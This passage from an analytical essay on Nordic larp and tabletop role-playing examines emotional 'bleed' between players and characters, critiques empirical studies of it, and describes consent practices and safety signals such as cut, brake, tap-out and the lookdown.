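Nearly all of them valued the experience anyway, though they didn't call it fun. They wanted to test their limits, explore dark emotions as they might in a novel, or come away with a lasting memory. Several thought they had learned something about peer pressure or powerlessness, and one player found that *Gang Rape* helped them reflect on having once been pressured into sex. Two players were disappointed that the experience hadn't been more intense. Montola compares such games to *Schindler's List*, which is unpleasant to watch but rewarding, and to bungee jumping.

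Montola's own theory suggests a less flattering explanation for the players' satisfaction. People who volunteer for a horrible evening experience dissonance if they conclude that it was pointless, so they have a motive to find it worthwhile. The same might be true of participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which Montola cites. They believed they were giving someone painful electric shocks, and 84% later said they were glad to have taken part. The interviews aren't enough to determine how much of the players' satisfaction comes from this motive, and they provide little evidence about how less experienced players would react.

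Players also responded differently to the two scenarios. None of those interviewed regretted playing *Gang Rape*. But of the two men who had played the man in *The Journey*, one said he could have done without it, and the other hated it, cried a lot, took short breaks to ease his breathing, and stayed partly out of respect for the others. A third player, whom Montola didn't interview, left early. These players learned how bleak the story was only while playing, which may be why they had a bad experience. The role itself may be another reason, because the man does nothing to stop what happens, and Montola notes that players seemed to loathe him for it.

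### *Just a Little Lovin'*

A full larp can combine many of these techniques. Tor Kjetil Edland and Hanne Grasmo designed *Just a Little Lovin'* about the arrival of AIDS in New York, and first ran it near Oslo in 2011. Each run has 54 to 70 players, who play gay men, lesbians and their friends, and a circle of young cancer survivors. The characters all celebrate the Fourth of July at a former rehabilitation centre. The organisers' web page *About the larp* states that the goal is for every character to have important friendships, experience some love and feel the fear of death.

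The players play three parties, in 1982, 1983 and 1984. Each runs from about five in the afternoon until eleven the next morning, with dinner, usually a drag show, fireworks, sleep and breakfast. Because the programme hardly changes, players notice who is missing. Between the acts they step out of character, discuss what isn't working, and hold a "lottery of death". Each player puts in a number of tokens that depends on how dangerously the character has lived, and the draw helps decide who falls ill and dies. The players know that the epidemic is coming but not whom it will kill, so a player waiting for the draw feels the same uncertainty her character will have. At the end the dead characters lie in caskets, and someone closes the lids.

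Players agree on a sex scene, simulate it with oversized pink wooden phalluses, and then speak a monologue to suggest intimacy. Scenes from a character's past, future or dreams take place in a separate room. These techniques are obviously artificial, but they may still help designers who want strong feelings. Grasmo and Stenros (2022), in *Nordic Erotic Larp*, argue that newer rules for erotic scenes allow for arousal through "layered alibis". A stylised technique probably gives players a second excuse in addition to the character, and many wouldn't play the scene without it. So designers who want bleed may strengthen the alibi, rather than weaken it, where players would otherwise hold back.

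In *Foreword*, his introduction to the larp's published script, Stenros (2021) describes playing Mr T, the host, whose young friends, lovers and protégés began to die. Stenros had grown up gay in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when people thought of HIV as a death sentence. The scenes were so close to that experience that he considered leaving. Ten years later, he still calls it his most profound larp experience and says he misses "these people".

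This is close-to-home play at its most effective, though the larp was open to everyone and many players had no such history. Most of the published accounts are enthusiastic. *The Book of Just a Little Lovin' (2013 Denmark Run)* (Gronemann and Raasted, 2013) collects reactions from players in the third run, but Raasted himself writes that the emotional impact was heavy for many but not all. The group was also partly self-selected. Nynne Søs Rasmussen, one of the organisers, estimates that more than 60% of those who first signed up cancelled and were replaced. She wondered whether the subject or the phalluses had scared them off, and admits that when she played in the first run, she avoided trying the phalluses before the larp. Petter Karlsson, who helped run the larp twice, says that some players in the first run were unsure how to use the techniques and often didn't, until organisers added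 workshops on site.

Edland later reused the setting and some of the rules in *I Say a Little Prayer*, a five-hour freeform scenario for five players that uses no costumes or props. He evidently thought the material could work without the lake, the fireworks and sixty guests.

A more general reason for caution is that the people best placed to describe bleed often have a reason to admire the game that caused it. In *The Making of Nordic Larp*, Stenros and Montola (2011) report Henrik Örnebring's complaint, which seems right, that most writing about Nordic larp comes from people in the scene. They also seem right that an onlooker misses what it feels like to take part, which is why they required each game description in their own book to have an author who had played or organised the game.

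### Is strong emotion worth anything, and did anyone agree to it?

One objection to designing for bleed is that a player can weep at an imaginary funeral without learning anything about AIDS. Another is that she can end up weeping at something she never agreed to, because nobody knows in advance what the other players will improvise. Designers have a better answer to the second objection.

The critic Philip Teir raised a related worry in the Swedish newspaper *Expressen* before anyone had played *Just a Little Lovin'*. He argued that in theatre a playwright and a director treat a subject with care, and he doubted that a game designer could take their place. He also asked who has the right to play at being sick. Stenros replies that the people who made the larp were queer, had worked extensively with HIV and AIDS, and did a lot of research first, and that people with HIV have since played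 it. He concedes that the original design team didn't include members of every group the larp portrays, and that a player can take part without honesty or commitment.

That is a good answer to the charge of carelessness, but it doesn't show that anyone learns from the emotion. Montola's interviewees were surprisingly sceptical. A man who had played an attacker said he had no idea what rape really is. Another thought he had learned that once you are in it "there is no way back". But the rules had forbidden him to pause, so he may have learned only how hard it is to stop when the rules tell you to continue. Pohjola's utopia would have the same problem, since players might get along in it because he had told them how to play.

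What players learn about themselves is more credible. Someone who invents cruelties under pressure in a game has some evidence that he can. But he might have learned as much by talking. Wrigstad told Montola that the most successful run of his scenario was probably one that never took place. A group of women had asked him to run it, then spent two hours talking themselves out of it. He refused to push them because he thought that would be unethical, and they talked about rape for the rest of the night. The prospect of playing seems to have been enough to start the conversation.

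Designers can reply to objections about consent that they tell players what they are signing up for, as Wrigstad's booklet does about as thoroughly as possible. Players can't know in advance every line that others will make up, but people also agree to boxing matches without knowing every punch. A harder problem is that players can't predict their own reactions. Stenros knew that *Just a Little Lovin'* was about AIDS, and he still nearly left. Leaving can also be difficult. Some of Montola's interviewees felt they owed it to the others to continue, or thought that stopping halfway would feel worse than finishing. The breaks between the acts of *Just a Little Lovin'* help because a player can ask for a change without interrupting a scene.

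One woman who had played the victim in *Gang Rape* answered the objection by saying that the ethical problem arises when people refuse to deal with such issues. She may be right about the subject, but that doesn't mean players can do without a warning. Players of *Gang Rape* had one, starting with the title, whereas those who fared worst in Montola's study had signed up for *The Journey*, which people thought was the easier scenario.

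## What have studies measured in role-players?

Montola's interviews with fifteen volunteers showed that a two-hour scenario can leave players shaking, but not whether one kind of character produces more bleed than another. That is hard to find out because players usually choose their own characters. If people who play brooding assassins report more bleed than people who play bakers, the character may be the cause, or people who bleed easily may be drawn to assassins. A researcher can separate these explanations by assigning characters at random, as Scholte Albers and de Wit did with the *Dungeons & Dragons* players who answered their questionnaire.

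### Similar, idealised and opposite characters

The 42 players came from four Discord servers and Reddit. All played online in a format called West Marches, in which a large community shares one fictional world and whoever is free joins a session, so there are no fixed groups. Between sessions, players can chat in character in text channels that represent taverns and forests.

Each player took an online personality test that assigned them a Myers-Briggs type and listed its strengths and weaknesses. Many psychologists reject Myers-Briggs as a measure of personality, but Scholte Albers and de Wit used it only to suggest traits. They told eighteen players to give their character at least one strength and one weakness from their own list. Another thirteen had to turn one of their own weaknesses into a strength, so a disorganised player might create an organised character. The other eleven reversed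 every letter of their type and picked traits from the opposite type's list. Everyone then played as they liked for three months and filled in the bleed questionnaire, which is scored from 1 to 5.

| Character | Players | Mean bleed-in | Mean bleed-out | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 18 | 3.07 | 2.78 | 0.29 more bleed-in (p = .01) |
| Idealised | 13 | 3.31 | 3.19 | 0.12 more bleed-in (p = .38) |
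| Opposite | 11 | 3.22 | 3.49 | 0.27 more bleed-out (p = .22) |

The p-value is the probability of finding a gap at least this large if there were no real gap. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05, so only the gap for similar characters qualifies.

Scholte Albers and de Wit count this result as confirmation of their prediction that similar characters would produce stronger bleed-in and weaker bleed-out. But the players with similar characters reported the least bleed-in of the three groups, and it exceeded their bleed-out only because their bleed-out was even lower. The editors of the International Journal of Role-Playing, introducing the study in March 2026, wrote that a character who greatly resembles the player facilitates bleed "on all fronts". The averages suggest close to the opposite.

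Bleed-in and bleed-out scores are hard to compare because they come from different statements. Most people would find it easier to agree that their characters share their politics than to agree that they carry themselves differently after a session. A higher score for one might therefore mean only that its statements are easier to agree with.

The non-significant gaps are also hard to interpret. The gap for opposite characters is nearly as large as the gap for similar ones, but it comes from eleven people whose answers varied more. Scholte Albers and de Wit had calculated that they needed 41 people to detect a medium-sized gap between bleed-in and bleed-out. They had 42, but ran the test separately in groups of 18, 13 and 11. So although they report that idealised characters produce equal amounts of both, they only failed to find a difference among thirteen people.

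Comparing the three groups on the same statements is more informative. Scholte Albers and de Wit ordered the characters from similar through idealised to opposite, and found that each step was associated with about 0.36 more points of bleed-out (p = .03). For bleed-in, the increase was only 0.09 points per step, which could easily be chance. Character type accounted for 11% of the variance in players' bleed-out scores. The article's discussion attributes 41.2% to character type, but that figure comes from a different analysis, in which the predictor was immersion.

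A result with p = .03 from 42 people, in one of many tests, is suggestive at best. The instructions were also mild, since a player with an "opposite" character needed only one strength and one weakness from the other list. Scholte Albers and de Wit didn't check later whether the characters had stayed as different as planned. If opposite characters were harder to keep playing, the players who finished may also have been unusually keen.

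The missing effect on bleed-in may be due to the questionnaire. Researchers often check a set of statements with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. They commonly look for at least .70. The bleed-out statements scored .88, but the bleed-in statements scored only .66. One of the nine bleed-in statements is about finding it hard to separate other players' actions from their characters' actions, and another is about being grateful when others make the difference clear. A player could agree with both without putting anything of herself into her character.

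### Immersion and hours of play

Immersion predicted bleed much better than the type of character did. Scholte Albers and de Wit asked players 21 questions about immersion, such as whether they lost track of time. Immersion accounted for about 17% of the variance in bleed-in and 41% in bleed-out. Players who scored one point higher on immersion typically scored about one point higher on bleed-out.

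They explain this with *self-presence*, the experience of the character as one's actual self. In their model, immersion produces self-presence, which produces bleed. But players answered all the questions at the end of the three months, so the data can't confirm that order. Someone who felt sad for days after a session may remember the session as more absorbing than it was.

Some of the questions also overlap. On the self-presence questionnaire, players report how happy they feel when happy events happen to their character. One of the bleed-out statements is "When my character is happy, I notice I myself am getting happier too." Anyone who gives a high answer to the first will probably agree with the second. Both cover what a player feels while the character is happy, not whether the feeling outlasts the game. A player who carries no feelings out of the game could therefore still get a high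 bleed-out score.

The number of hours players spent in character had no detectable effect on either kind of bleed. Scholte Albers and de Wit conclude that the length of play doesn't matter, but their evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion. They tested hours in a statistical model that already included immersion, so if long hours increase bleed by making players more immersed, that effect would be counted under immersion. Everyone had also played their character for about three months, so the study can't show whether a campaign lasting years produces more bleed.

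### Moral dilemmas for invented heroes

In *Identity Fusion between Imaginary Characters and Oneself During Moral Dilemmas*, Holmes, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied people who were mostly not experienced role-players. In the first of two studies, 80 people created a *Dungeons & Dragons* character on a website, read five moral dilemmas and wrote what the character would do. In one dilemma, the character has run out of food on the way to fight a witch. An owlbear, a large bear with an owl's face, limps out of the undergrowth with an arrow in its side and growls, trying to hide its young. The character can kill it, tend the wound or leave it alone.

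One participant invented a barbarian called Timmus and gave him "an insatiable bloodlust", but Timmus turned out to be sensitive and kind. The participant wrote, "I suspect this is me rather than my character", which is a clear description of bleed-in.

Participants then filled in two kinds of scale. The *cognitive permeation* scale, which Holmes and colleagues devised, measures something very close to bleed. Participants rate their agreement with twelve statements about thoughts, emotions and skills from 1 to 7. Some statements concern effects on the character, such as the participant's own moral views influencing its decisions. Others concern effects on the participant, such as feeling insulted if someone insulted the character. Holmes and colleagues left out the full scale's four other statements, which concern relationships between players, because everyone played alone.

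The other scales measured *identity fusion*, a gut feeling of being one with a group or person. Psychologists have mostly studied people's fusion with groups, but they have also studied fusion with individuals such as Donald Trump. Participants rated seven statements about their character. They also chose from pictures in which two circles, one for themselves and one for the character, overlapped to different degrees.

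People with higher permeation scores reported much more fusion. Each additional point of permeation was associated with 0.88 more points on the seven fusion statements, after adjusting for age, gender, experience, enjoyment of the dilemmas and engagement with them. People who found the dilemmas more engaging also tended to report more permeation, but enjoyment was not independently related to it.

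For the second study, Holmes and colleagues recruited 263 people, almost half of whom had never played a role-playing game, and registered their main analyses in advance. They measured fusion after people had created a character and again after six dilemmas. The average on the seven statements rose from 4.34 to 4.59 out of 7, and the average overlap of the circles rose from 51% to 53%. Both increases were statistically significant, but Holmes and colleagues call them exceptionally small.

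The study had no comparison group, so the dilemmas may not have caused the increase. People may feel closer to anyone they have spent time writing about, or may simply give a slightly higher answer the second time they are asked. Researchers could test this by having half the participants create a character but then write about what someone else's character would do.

Holmes and colleagues conclude that fictional characters influence people's own identities. But scores on the permeation and fusion scales can agree even when the character has not influenced the participant. Suppose a woman creates a warrior called Alma and gives the character her own temper, politics and sense of humour. She can truthfully say that her views shaped Alma's decisions and that Alma feels like part of her. She would score high on fusion, which measures how close someone feels to a character, and on half of the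 permeation statements, even though Alma had not changed her at all.

The second study gives another reason for doubt. Participants answered the permeation questions after the dilemmas, but their answers also predicted the fusion they had reported *before* the dilemmas, when the character had not yet done anything. Much of the link must therefore come from something else, such as how participants designed their characters or how they tend to answer such questions. Permeation still predicted the later fusion score after Holmes and colleagues controlled for the earlier one. That is better evidence, but participants filled in the two scales one after the other and may have tried to be consistent.

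Participants rated their own personality and moral identity as well as their character's, but only at the end of the study. If they had also rated themselves before creating the character, Holmes and colleagues could have run a more direct test by checking whether a timid person described herself as bolder after playing a bold knight.

### Does an unlike character protect a player from bleed?

In an experiment by Scholte Albers and de Wit, players whose characters were their opposites had the highest average bleed-out, and their bleed-in was no lower than that of players with similar characters. Bowman and other earlier writers on bleed had suggested that a character similar to the player weakens the alibi and so increases bleed. If so, a player who wants to avoid bleed should play someone very different, but the experiment does not support this advice.

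Holmes and colleagues also tested similarity by calculating the distance between the participant's and the character's personality scores, treating each set of scores as a point in space with one dimension for each of five traits. They did the same for moral identity, which covers how much someone resembles a hero, villain, victim or beneficiary. Neither distance predicted permeation or fusion after they controlled for participants' other answers.

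Without those adjustments, participants did feel more fused with characters who were morally like them. After the dilemmas, the correlation between moral distance and the overlap of the circles was −.45, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This doesn't show that morally similar characters affect people more, only that people feel closer to them.

In research on computer games, Snodgrass, Sagstetter and colleagues (2025) note in *Player-avatar bonds and gaming benefits and risks* that a perceived gap between a player's actual self and her avatar's is associated with both benefits and risks. Being different from one's character therefore doesn't seem simply protective in these games either.

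But none of this tests the kind of similarity that bleed designers rely on. In Østergaard's *Fat Man Down*, a fat man plays a fat man, whatever his personality. Stenros nearly left *Just a Little Lovin'* because he had grown up with the fear of HIV, and he might have wanted to leave even if his character had had the opposite temperament. A quiet, careful woman whose husband has just died could play a loud, reckless widow and be devastated. A player who wants to avoid bleed should probably pay more attention to what the character will go through than to the character's personality.

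A low bleed score doesn't mean that a player was comfortable, either. One participant with a similar character told Scholte Albers and de Wit, "I felt very vulnerable and exposed playing this character." Players with opposite characters often found them unnatural to play, but generally described the experience as positive. One said that his aloof character had annoyed him and had also improved his social skills. Three of the nine bleed-out statements are about self-development or seeing something differently, so some of the extra bleed-out in this group may be what people learn from practising something difficult. (The article describes participant 29 as playing an opposite character in one place and a similar one in another, so readers should treat the matching of comments to groups with a little care.)

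Scholte Albers and de Wit use Diana Leonard and Tessa Thurman's *Bleed-out on the Brain* (2018), a neuroscientific account of bleed, to explain why opposite characters might produce more bleed-out. As they summarise it, the more mental effort a player spends on taking a character's perspective, the less remains for self-regulation, which includes telling one's own thoughts, feelings and impulses apart from the character's. Playing an opposite character takes more effort, so the player is less able to make that distinction.

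This hypothesis is reasonable and fits the players' complaints that opposite characters were hard to play. But Scholte Albers and de Wit proposed it after seeing the results, and they didn't measure effort. It also explains confusion during play better than bleed afterwards. When the session ends, the player no longer has to think as the character, so her capacity for self-regulation should recover, yet people report sadness that lasts until the next morning.

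The hypothesis makes testable predictions. Players who have to remember a seven-digit number during a scene should report more bleed-out than players who don't, unless the extra task spoils their immersion. Bleed-out should also decrease as a player gets used to a difficult character, whereas many players expect it to increase as they become attached to the character.

The rival explanation, that players simply notice bleed more easily when the character is unlike them, would produce the same scores.

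### Bonds with characters and self-esteem

*Tabletop Role-Playing Games as Drama Therapy in the Wild* (2026), by Colorado State University anthropologist Jeffrey Snodgrass and nine colleagues, examines whether the bond between player and character is associated with a better view of oneself. A news article by Dolan (2026), *Tabletop games like D&D act as "drama therapy in the wild"*, describes a survey of 149 North American gamers and interviews with 54 role-players. Only 31% of the people surveyed, or about 46, mainly played tabletop role-playing games. The rest preferred computer games, including shooters.

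Each player chose a description of their main character: an object on a screen, an extension of themselves, a "symbiote" whose identity blends with theirs, or a completely separate being. They also answered 25 questions about recent improvements in how they saw themselves, including self-esteem, sense of belonging and belief that they could reach their goals. Players who thought of the character as a symbiote or a separate being reported substantially greater improvements than those who thought of it as an object.

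The result for characters seen as separate persons is unexpected if bleed-out depends on merging with a character. A player who sees her character this way would presumably draw the two circles in Holmes and colleagues' test far apart and get a low fusion score. A participant in Scholte Albers and de Wit's study described a character as "more of a friend than a part of myself". If characters do improve people's view of themselves, some may do so as a friend would.

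The survey can't establish that bonding with a character causes people to improve. People whose lives are going well may have more energy to invest in a character. People who love the hobby may also credit it for improvements that had other causes, and the survey asked them to judge their own improvement. The researchers recorded social support, weekly hours of play and how easily people become absorbed in imaginary experiences. These measures can help rule out some other explanations, but they can't show whether the bond or the improvement came first.

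Tabletop players reported more benefit than other gamers, which the researchers attribute to deeper bonds with their characters. The interviews suggest that friendship between players also contributes. Some groups had stayed together for decades and helped look after each other's children, and people with friends like that are likely to feel that they belong, regardless of how attached they are to their characters. Other interviewees described something closer to bleed-out. They had deliberately created characters with traits they disliked in themselves, and came to treat themselves more kindly after playing them.

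Questions about improvement are bound to miss some of the effects of role-playing. *D&D and You* (Thomas, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eleven British players aged 18 to 25, most of whom had a diagnosed mental health condition. One player, called Ashe in the study, was adopted and said that playing in a group of characters who had become a family made it easier to accept adoptive siblings as brothers. But Ashe had also sometimes gone too far and decided that therapy was unnecessary "because I'm not me anymore". Even these interviews probably make role-playing look better than it is, because volunteers needed a character they were happy to discuss, and someone whose character had made them miserable might not have applied.

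### Are role-players different from other people?

In a preliminary analysis of 332 survey responses, people who had larped in the past year scored higher than other respondents on openness to experience, extraversion and neuroticism. They also scored higher on absorption and on avoidant attachment, a tendency to keep emotional distance from people close to them.

The survey can't show whether larp makes people more absorbed in what they imagine, or more neurotic, because it would produce the same result if larp had no effect on anyone's personality. People who get easily absorbed have an obvious reason to take up larp, and people who don't may try it once and dislike it.

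How researchers recruit participants also causes problems. *Through the looking glass* (1999), a study of player and character selves, warns that people who prefer to socialise by email are probably more introverted than average, whether or not they play. The warning concerns email surveys and games by post, but researchers who recruit in online communities have a similar problem. The paper praises an earlier study by Jennifer Mulcahy for looking at differences among players instead of comparing players with everyone else. This is usually better for research on bleed, because everyone in the sample has at least chosen to play.

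A larp with more applicants than places could provide a much better comparison if it chose its players by lot, because both the players and the people who lost the draw would have wanted to play. If researchers tested all the applicants before the draw and again six months after the larp, a difference between the two groups would be good evidence that the larp had an effect.

### Cause, duration and direction

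Of the findings about bleed, only the one about character type comes from random assignment. Chance decided who received the instructions for an opposite character, so those instructions may well have caused the extra bleed-out, if the difference is real. The findings about immersion, fusion and bonds are all correlations. Larger surveys wouldn't fix this. Banks, Bowman and Wasserman (2017), in *A bard in the hand*, surveyed 1,135 *Dungeons & Dragons* players about how they identify with their characters, but even a thousand answers can't show whether identifying with a character causes bleed or results from it. (This Bowman is Nicholas David Bowman, not Sarah Lynne Bowman.)

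Researchers can make immersion easier or harder, though they can't order people to be immersed. They could ask players at half the tables to speak as their characters and players at the other half to describe their characters in the third person, then compare bleed between the two groups.

A role-playing programme may help its players for reasons other than bleed. *Can playing Dungeons and Dragons be good for you?* is a pilot study of a ten-week programme in which people who are prone to social anxiety and have some trouble controlling their video gaming play a tabletop game together in person. If they become less anxious, the cause could be playing the characters or having regular company for ten weeks. A second group that met just as often to play a board game without characters would help to separate these two explanations.

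None of the questionnaire studies followed players after they had stopped playing a character, so nobody has measured how long bleed-out lasts. Scholte Albers and de Wit asked once about the whole three months. One of their statements is that emotions "often lingered" after a session, and a player might agree whether she was sad for an hour or a week. Holmes and colleagues measured fusion within a single sitting. The evidence for anything longer is still what people remember, like the year of grief that one man described to Bowman. Researchers could fairly easily do better by sending players the same short questions about their mood every evening for two weeks before a larp and two weeks after it.

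The direction of bleed is also uncertain, because the questionnaires rely on players to judge it. A player who agrees that her character has helped her develop her social skills is making a claim about cause, and she may be wrong. In their second study, Holmes and colleagues found that answers about effects on the character and answers about effects on the participant fell into two fairly distinct groups. They combined the answers into one score because the two-group model fitted the data poorly, so a high score could reflect effects in either direction.

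Researchers could test for bleed-in without asking players about causes. They could measure each player's mood before a session and have strangers who don't know the moods rate the characters' behaviour from a recording. If sad players' characters consistently seemed sadder, that would be good evidence.

In the same issue of the International Journal of Role-Playing, Joshua Juvrud discusses using physical measurements, including eye tracking, heart rate and the skin's electrical response, to study role-players. The editors say that this requires a highly controlled and stationary setting, which suits tabletop games better than outdoor larps. A heart monitor could pick up fear that a player doesn't mention, but it can't show whether the fear is hers or her character's.

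## How do larp players adjust or stop a scene?

Larp players have the same problem as a researcher with a heart monitor, but only a few seconds to solve it. If the woman playing a prisoner is crying, the person playing the inquisitor can't see whether she is upset or just acting well. Her words don't settle it either, because she may be enjoying the scene while her character screams "stop, please stop". Players couldn't act out a scene like this if they stopped whenever a character begged for mercy.

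Groups therefore agree on *safety tools*, which are signals or procedures for limiting, adjusting or stopping play. A signal has to be something no character would say or do by accident. Koljonen (2020), in *Larp Safety Design Fundamentals*, recalls that players in Finland shouted the English word "hold", which nobody would say by chance in a larp played in Finnish or Swedish. Everyone within earshot repeated it and stopped playing until the emergency was over. This is enough for an injury such as a broken ankle, because the injured player will notice it and nobody will resent the interruption. Most of the newer signals were created to deal with fear and bad memories, which are harder to handle.

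### Cut and brake

Nordic larpers have used "cut" and "brake" since the 1990s. When a player calls "cut", everyone who hears it stops playing. The others ask what she needs, but not why she called it. She can leave, rest somewhere quiet or go back to a milder version of the scene, and the rest carry on. A player calls "brake" when she wants the others to ease off, and play continues at a lower intensity.

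Morningstar writes in *Are You Crying for Real or Just Pretending* that players rarely call "cut". Calling it stops the game and draws the whole room's attention to the caller. "Brake" is less dramatic but vaguer. To use it, a player has to notice where the scene is heading before it gets there, and the other players have no standard instructions beyond looking after her. English speakers may also hear it as "break" and stop altogether.

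The organisers of New World Magischola, an American larp about a college of magic, replaced "brake" with "largo", a musical term for a slow tempo. Anyone who hears it takes a step back to show they have heard, tones down the shouting or flirting, and keeps playing. According to *Creating a Culture of Trust through Safety and Calibration Larp Mechanics* (Brown, 2022), the organisers also liked the word because it sounded like a spell.

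### The OK check-in

"Cut" and "brake" both require the unhappy player to speak first. In the OK check-in, anyone who is worried about her can ask if she is all right by catching her eye and making a ring with thumb and forefinger. She answers with a thumbs-up if she is fine, a thumbs-down if she isn't, or a flat hand if she is unsure. After a thumbs-up, play continues. Otherwise, the person who asked drops out of character and offers to take her to the off-game room, where an organiser is waiting to listen.

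Koljonen traces the gesture to American larpers in 2009 or 2010, who probably took it from scuba diving. In the basic version, the second player returned it. But people can return a gesture without thinking, as they return a wave, so in 2016 Maury Brown, Sarah Lynne Bowman and Harrison Greene gave the players of New World Magischola three possible answers. Some players pointed out that the flat hand and the thumbs-down had the same result. The designers kept both because many people who won't admit to being in trouble will admit to feeling so-so.

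### The tap-out and the lookdown

To tap out, a player taps another player's arm twice, and repeats it harder if the other player doesn't notice. Everyone involved stops. Anyone gripping the player who tapped out lets go of her, and anyone blocking the door moves aside. She can then leave or stay. If she stays, they resume a little less intensely, usually without speaking out of character. A player who is shouting at someone can tap out too. Koljonen introduced the technique at the Danish larp *Inside Hamlet* in 2015. She thinks she got it from professional wrestling and assumes that other groups had invented it independently.

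A player can leave a scene by using the lookdown. She holds a flat hand at her brow as if shading her eyes, looks down and walks away, while the others keep playing and don't follow her. Without such a gesture they might well follow, because a player whose character storms out in tears usually hopes somebody will come after her.

The designer Trine Lise Lindahl suggested the gesture to Koljonen in an Oslo bar in the spring of 2016. Koljonen mentioned it in a talk in Texas a few weeks later, and New World Magischola used it that summer. In some larps, a player who is too far away to tap anyone can also tap out by making the gesture and staying where she is.

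### Opting out without a penalty

These signals are part of what Koljonen calls opt-in and opt-out design. A player opts out when she leaves or refuses part of the play, even if her character would have gone through with it. In a larp that requires opting in, certain things can happen to a character only after the player has agreed to them.

Koljonen argues that a player can opt out only if nothing physical, social or fictional prevents her from leaving. Real ropes and locked doors are obvious obstacles, but the fiction can also be one, because a commoner can't normally walk out on a king who is speaking to him. At *Inside Hamlet* a commoner could, because the designers had decided that anyone at this bored, decadent court might tire of a conversation and wander off. In *Conscience* (2018), a Spanish larp inspired by the television series *Westworld*, players of androids could leave a scene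 by saying "battery low".

The social obstacle is the hardest to remove. People who have just been turned down often feel ashamed and sometimes lash out, and many players, particularly women and members of minorities, have learned to put up with discomfort to avoid that reaction. So Koljonen has players practise answering "thank you" when someone states a limit, and say aloud "it's not about me". Nobody may ask why a player tapped out. If players could tap out only for grave reasons, a player who had been raped would reveal something about her past each time she did it. She can keep it private if others also tap out for minor reasons, such as someone standing on their foot.

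Koljonen thinks a signal that players haven't practised together is worse than none, because it makes them feel safer than they are. The blogger Sesquipedality (2016) disagrees and argues that a signal that takes more than two sentences to explain is too complicated, and that a simple one probably needs no demonstration. That argument is right about understanding the signal, but practice also gets people used to interrupting strangers, which is the part they find difficult. Even simple gestures can go wrong. At New World Magischola, players raised a fist to the forehead to show they were speaking out of character, and some kept it there for the whole conversation until the organisers told them they could put it down.

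### Consent at New World Magischola

New World Magischola ran four times in the summer of 2016 at the University of Richmond in Virginia, with about 160 players each time. Most were new to larp or had played only in American campaigns, where a more powerful character might kill theirs at any moment. To avoid this, the organisers ruled that nothing could happen to a character without the player's consent. A wizard could cast any spell, but the target's player decided what it did.

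Before any violence or sexual content, players were supposed to step out of character and agree on what would happen. They could not touch each other unless they had agreed to it. Early negotiations tended to be too vague. Brown gives the hypothetical example of a player who consents to "physical role-play", expecting some shoving, and gets slapped in the face. By the fourth run, players who wanted no romance could put a coloured sticker on their name tags so that they didn't have to keep refusing it all weekend.

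The organisers also wrote two college counsellors into the fiction. Anyone could leave a scene by saying they needed to see a counsellor, and could then stay in character or talk about what was really wrong.

Players found a use for the lookdown that its inventors hadn't thought of. Some had wanted to attend a fictional class but stayed in their rooms because they were so afraid of arriving late. They began entering with a hand at the brow, and everyone behaved as if the latecomers had been there from the start. This surprised Koljonen. If she overslept at a larp, she would decide that her character had overslept too, and look forward to the detention. But she could trust the other players to make the detention fun, whereas many of these players came from competitive larps, where they had reason to expect humiliation.

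Players of competitive larps object that consent techniques let people avoid the consequences of what their characters do. In an article by Bowman, reposted by RPG Research as *LARP and Consent Culture*, the organiser Matthew Webb says he had received no complaints of this in three years of using them. When it matters who wins a fight and someone taps out, Koljonen suggests that the character with more points can still win without anyone acting it out.

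### An interrogation that goes too far

Suppose the accountant's larp uses the check-in, the tap-out and the lookdown. His inquisitor is standing over the prisoner and shouting questions about her faith while a guard grips her left arm. Her right arm is free because the rules require everyone to keep one hand free to signal. She begins to cry. The accountant isn't sure whether the player is all right, so he catches her eye and makes the OK sign low by his belt. She holds out a flat hand.

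The inquisitor's player stops shouting and quietly asks the woman he is questioning whether she wants to go to the off-game room. She whispers that she wants to stay but he is too close. He thanks her, walks to the far side of the table and asks the next question from there. People watching from the back of the hall may think the inquisitor has changed tactics.

Ten minutes later the inquisitor tells her that her sister will burn in the morning. The accountant playing him has kept his distance and hardly raised his voice, but the line reminds her of something she hadn't expected to think about this weekend. She raises her hand to her brow and turns to go. The guard lets go of her arm, and nobody follows. In character, the accountant announces that she may spend the night considering her answer, then calls the next witness. He doesn't ask her on Sunday what was wrong.

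He had done everything she asked, but the line still upset her because of what he said, not how he said it. She couldn't have warned him about it because she hadn't known it would.

### When the signals fail

The woman playing the prisoner noticed that she was upset, but players often don't, and designers were slow to accept this. In 2012 the larper Järvelä wrote that it was irresponsible of players not to know their own limits. In a 2014 reprint of the essay, Järvelä added that even experienced players are unfamiliar with their reactions under stress. Mochocki (2020), in *Rhetorics and mechanics of player safety in the Nordic-American larp discourse*, treats this as part of a larger change. Around 2010, larpers mostly expected a player in distress to speak up, but by 2016 they increasingly expected whoever started a risky scene to get agreement first. Bowman and Hugaas, in *Philosophies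 of Psychological Safety in Analog Role-playing Game Discourses*, agree that the emphasis shifted but remember more argument and a less orderly history.

A player may also know that she is in distress and be unable to act. Bowman and Hugaas mention freezing and fawning (trying to placate the person who seems threatening) among people's responses to a threat. Someone who has frozen won't call "cut" or tap anyone's arm. The other player could still check in with her, and should assume that something is wrong if she doesn't answer. Someone who is fawning may respond with a cheerful thumbs-up, which leaves the other player with only her face to go on, as he would have without any signals.

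Other players are able to signal but don't want to spoil the scene. If someone has remarked that gentler play is boring, a newcomer will probably stay silent or stay out of the room. Bowman and Hugaas note that high-status players may find the signals easier to use because they have more friends in the group to support them. Opponents of the signals fear that one very sensitive player could make everybody in a room tone down their play. Koljonen had never heard of this happening. She adds that such a player would be following the rules, and that the fault would lie with the designer or with anyone who shamed the player for it.

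These signals can fail for practical reasons. Players can't see a check-in in the dark, and they aren't looking for one in a crowded fight. A tap-out comes too late if someone has already grabbed the player from behind, so larps that rely on it need to ban surprises and require players to approach slowly enough for others to react. None of the signals helps with distress that starts after the larp ends, which is one reason many larps also hold a conversation afterward.

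### Do signals spoil immersion?

Mochocki reports an objection many American larpers made to the check-in. A player who is deeply immersed as an abused prisoner, and enjoying it, doesn't want her guard to ask whether she is all right, because the question reminds her that he is a considerate man who is worried about her. Negotiating consent takes longer and interrupts her more.

Bowman replies that immersion is a matter of degree. A signal may weaken it briefly, but players who trust each other take chances they would otherwise avoid. Koljonen likewise says that players consistently become braver once they know nobody will force them to stay in a scene.

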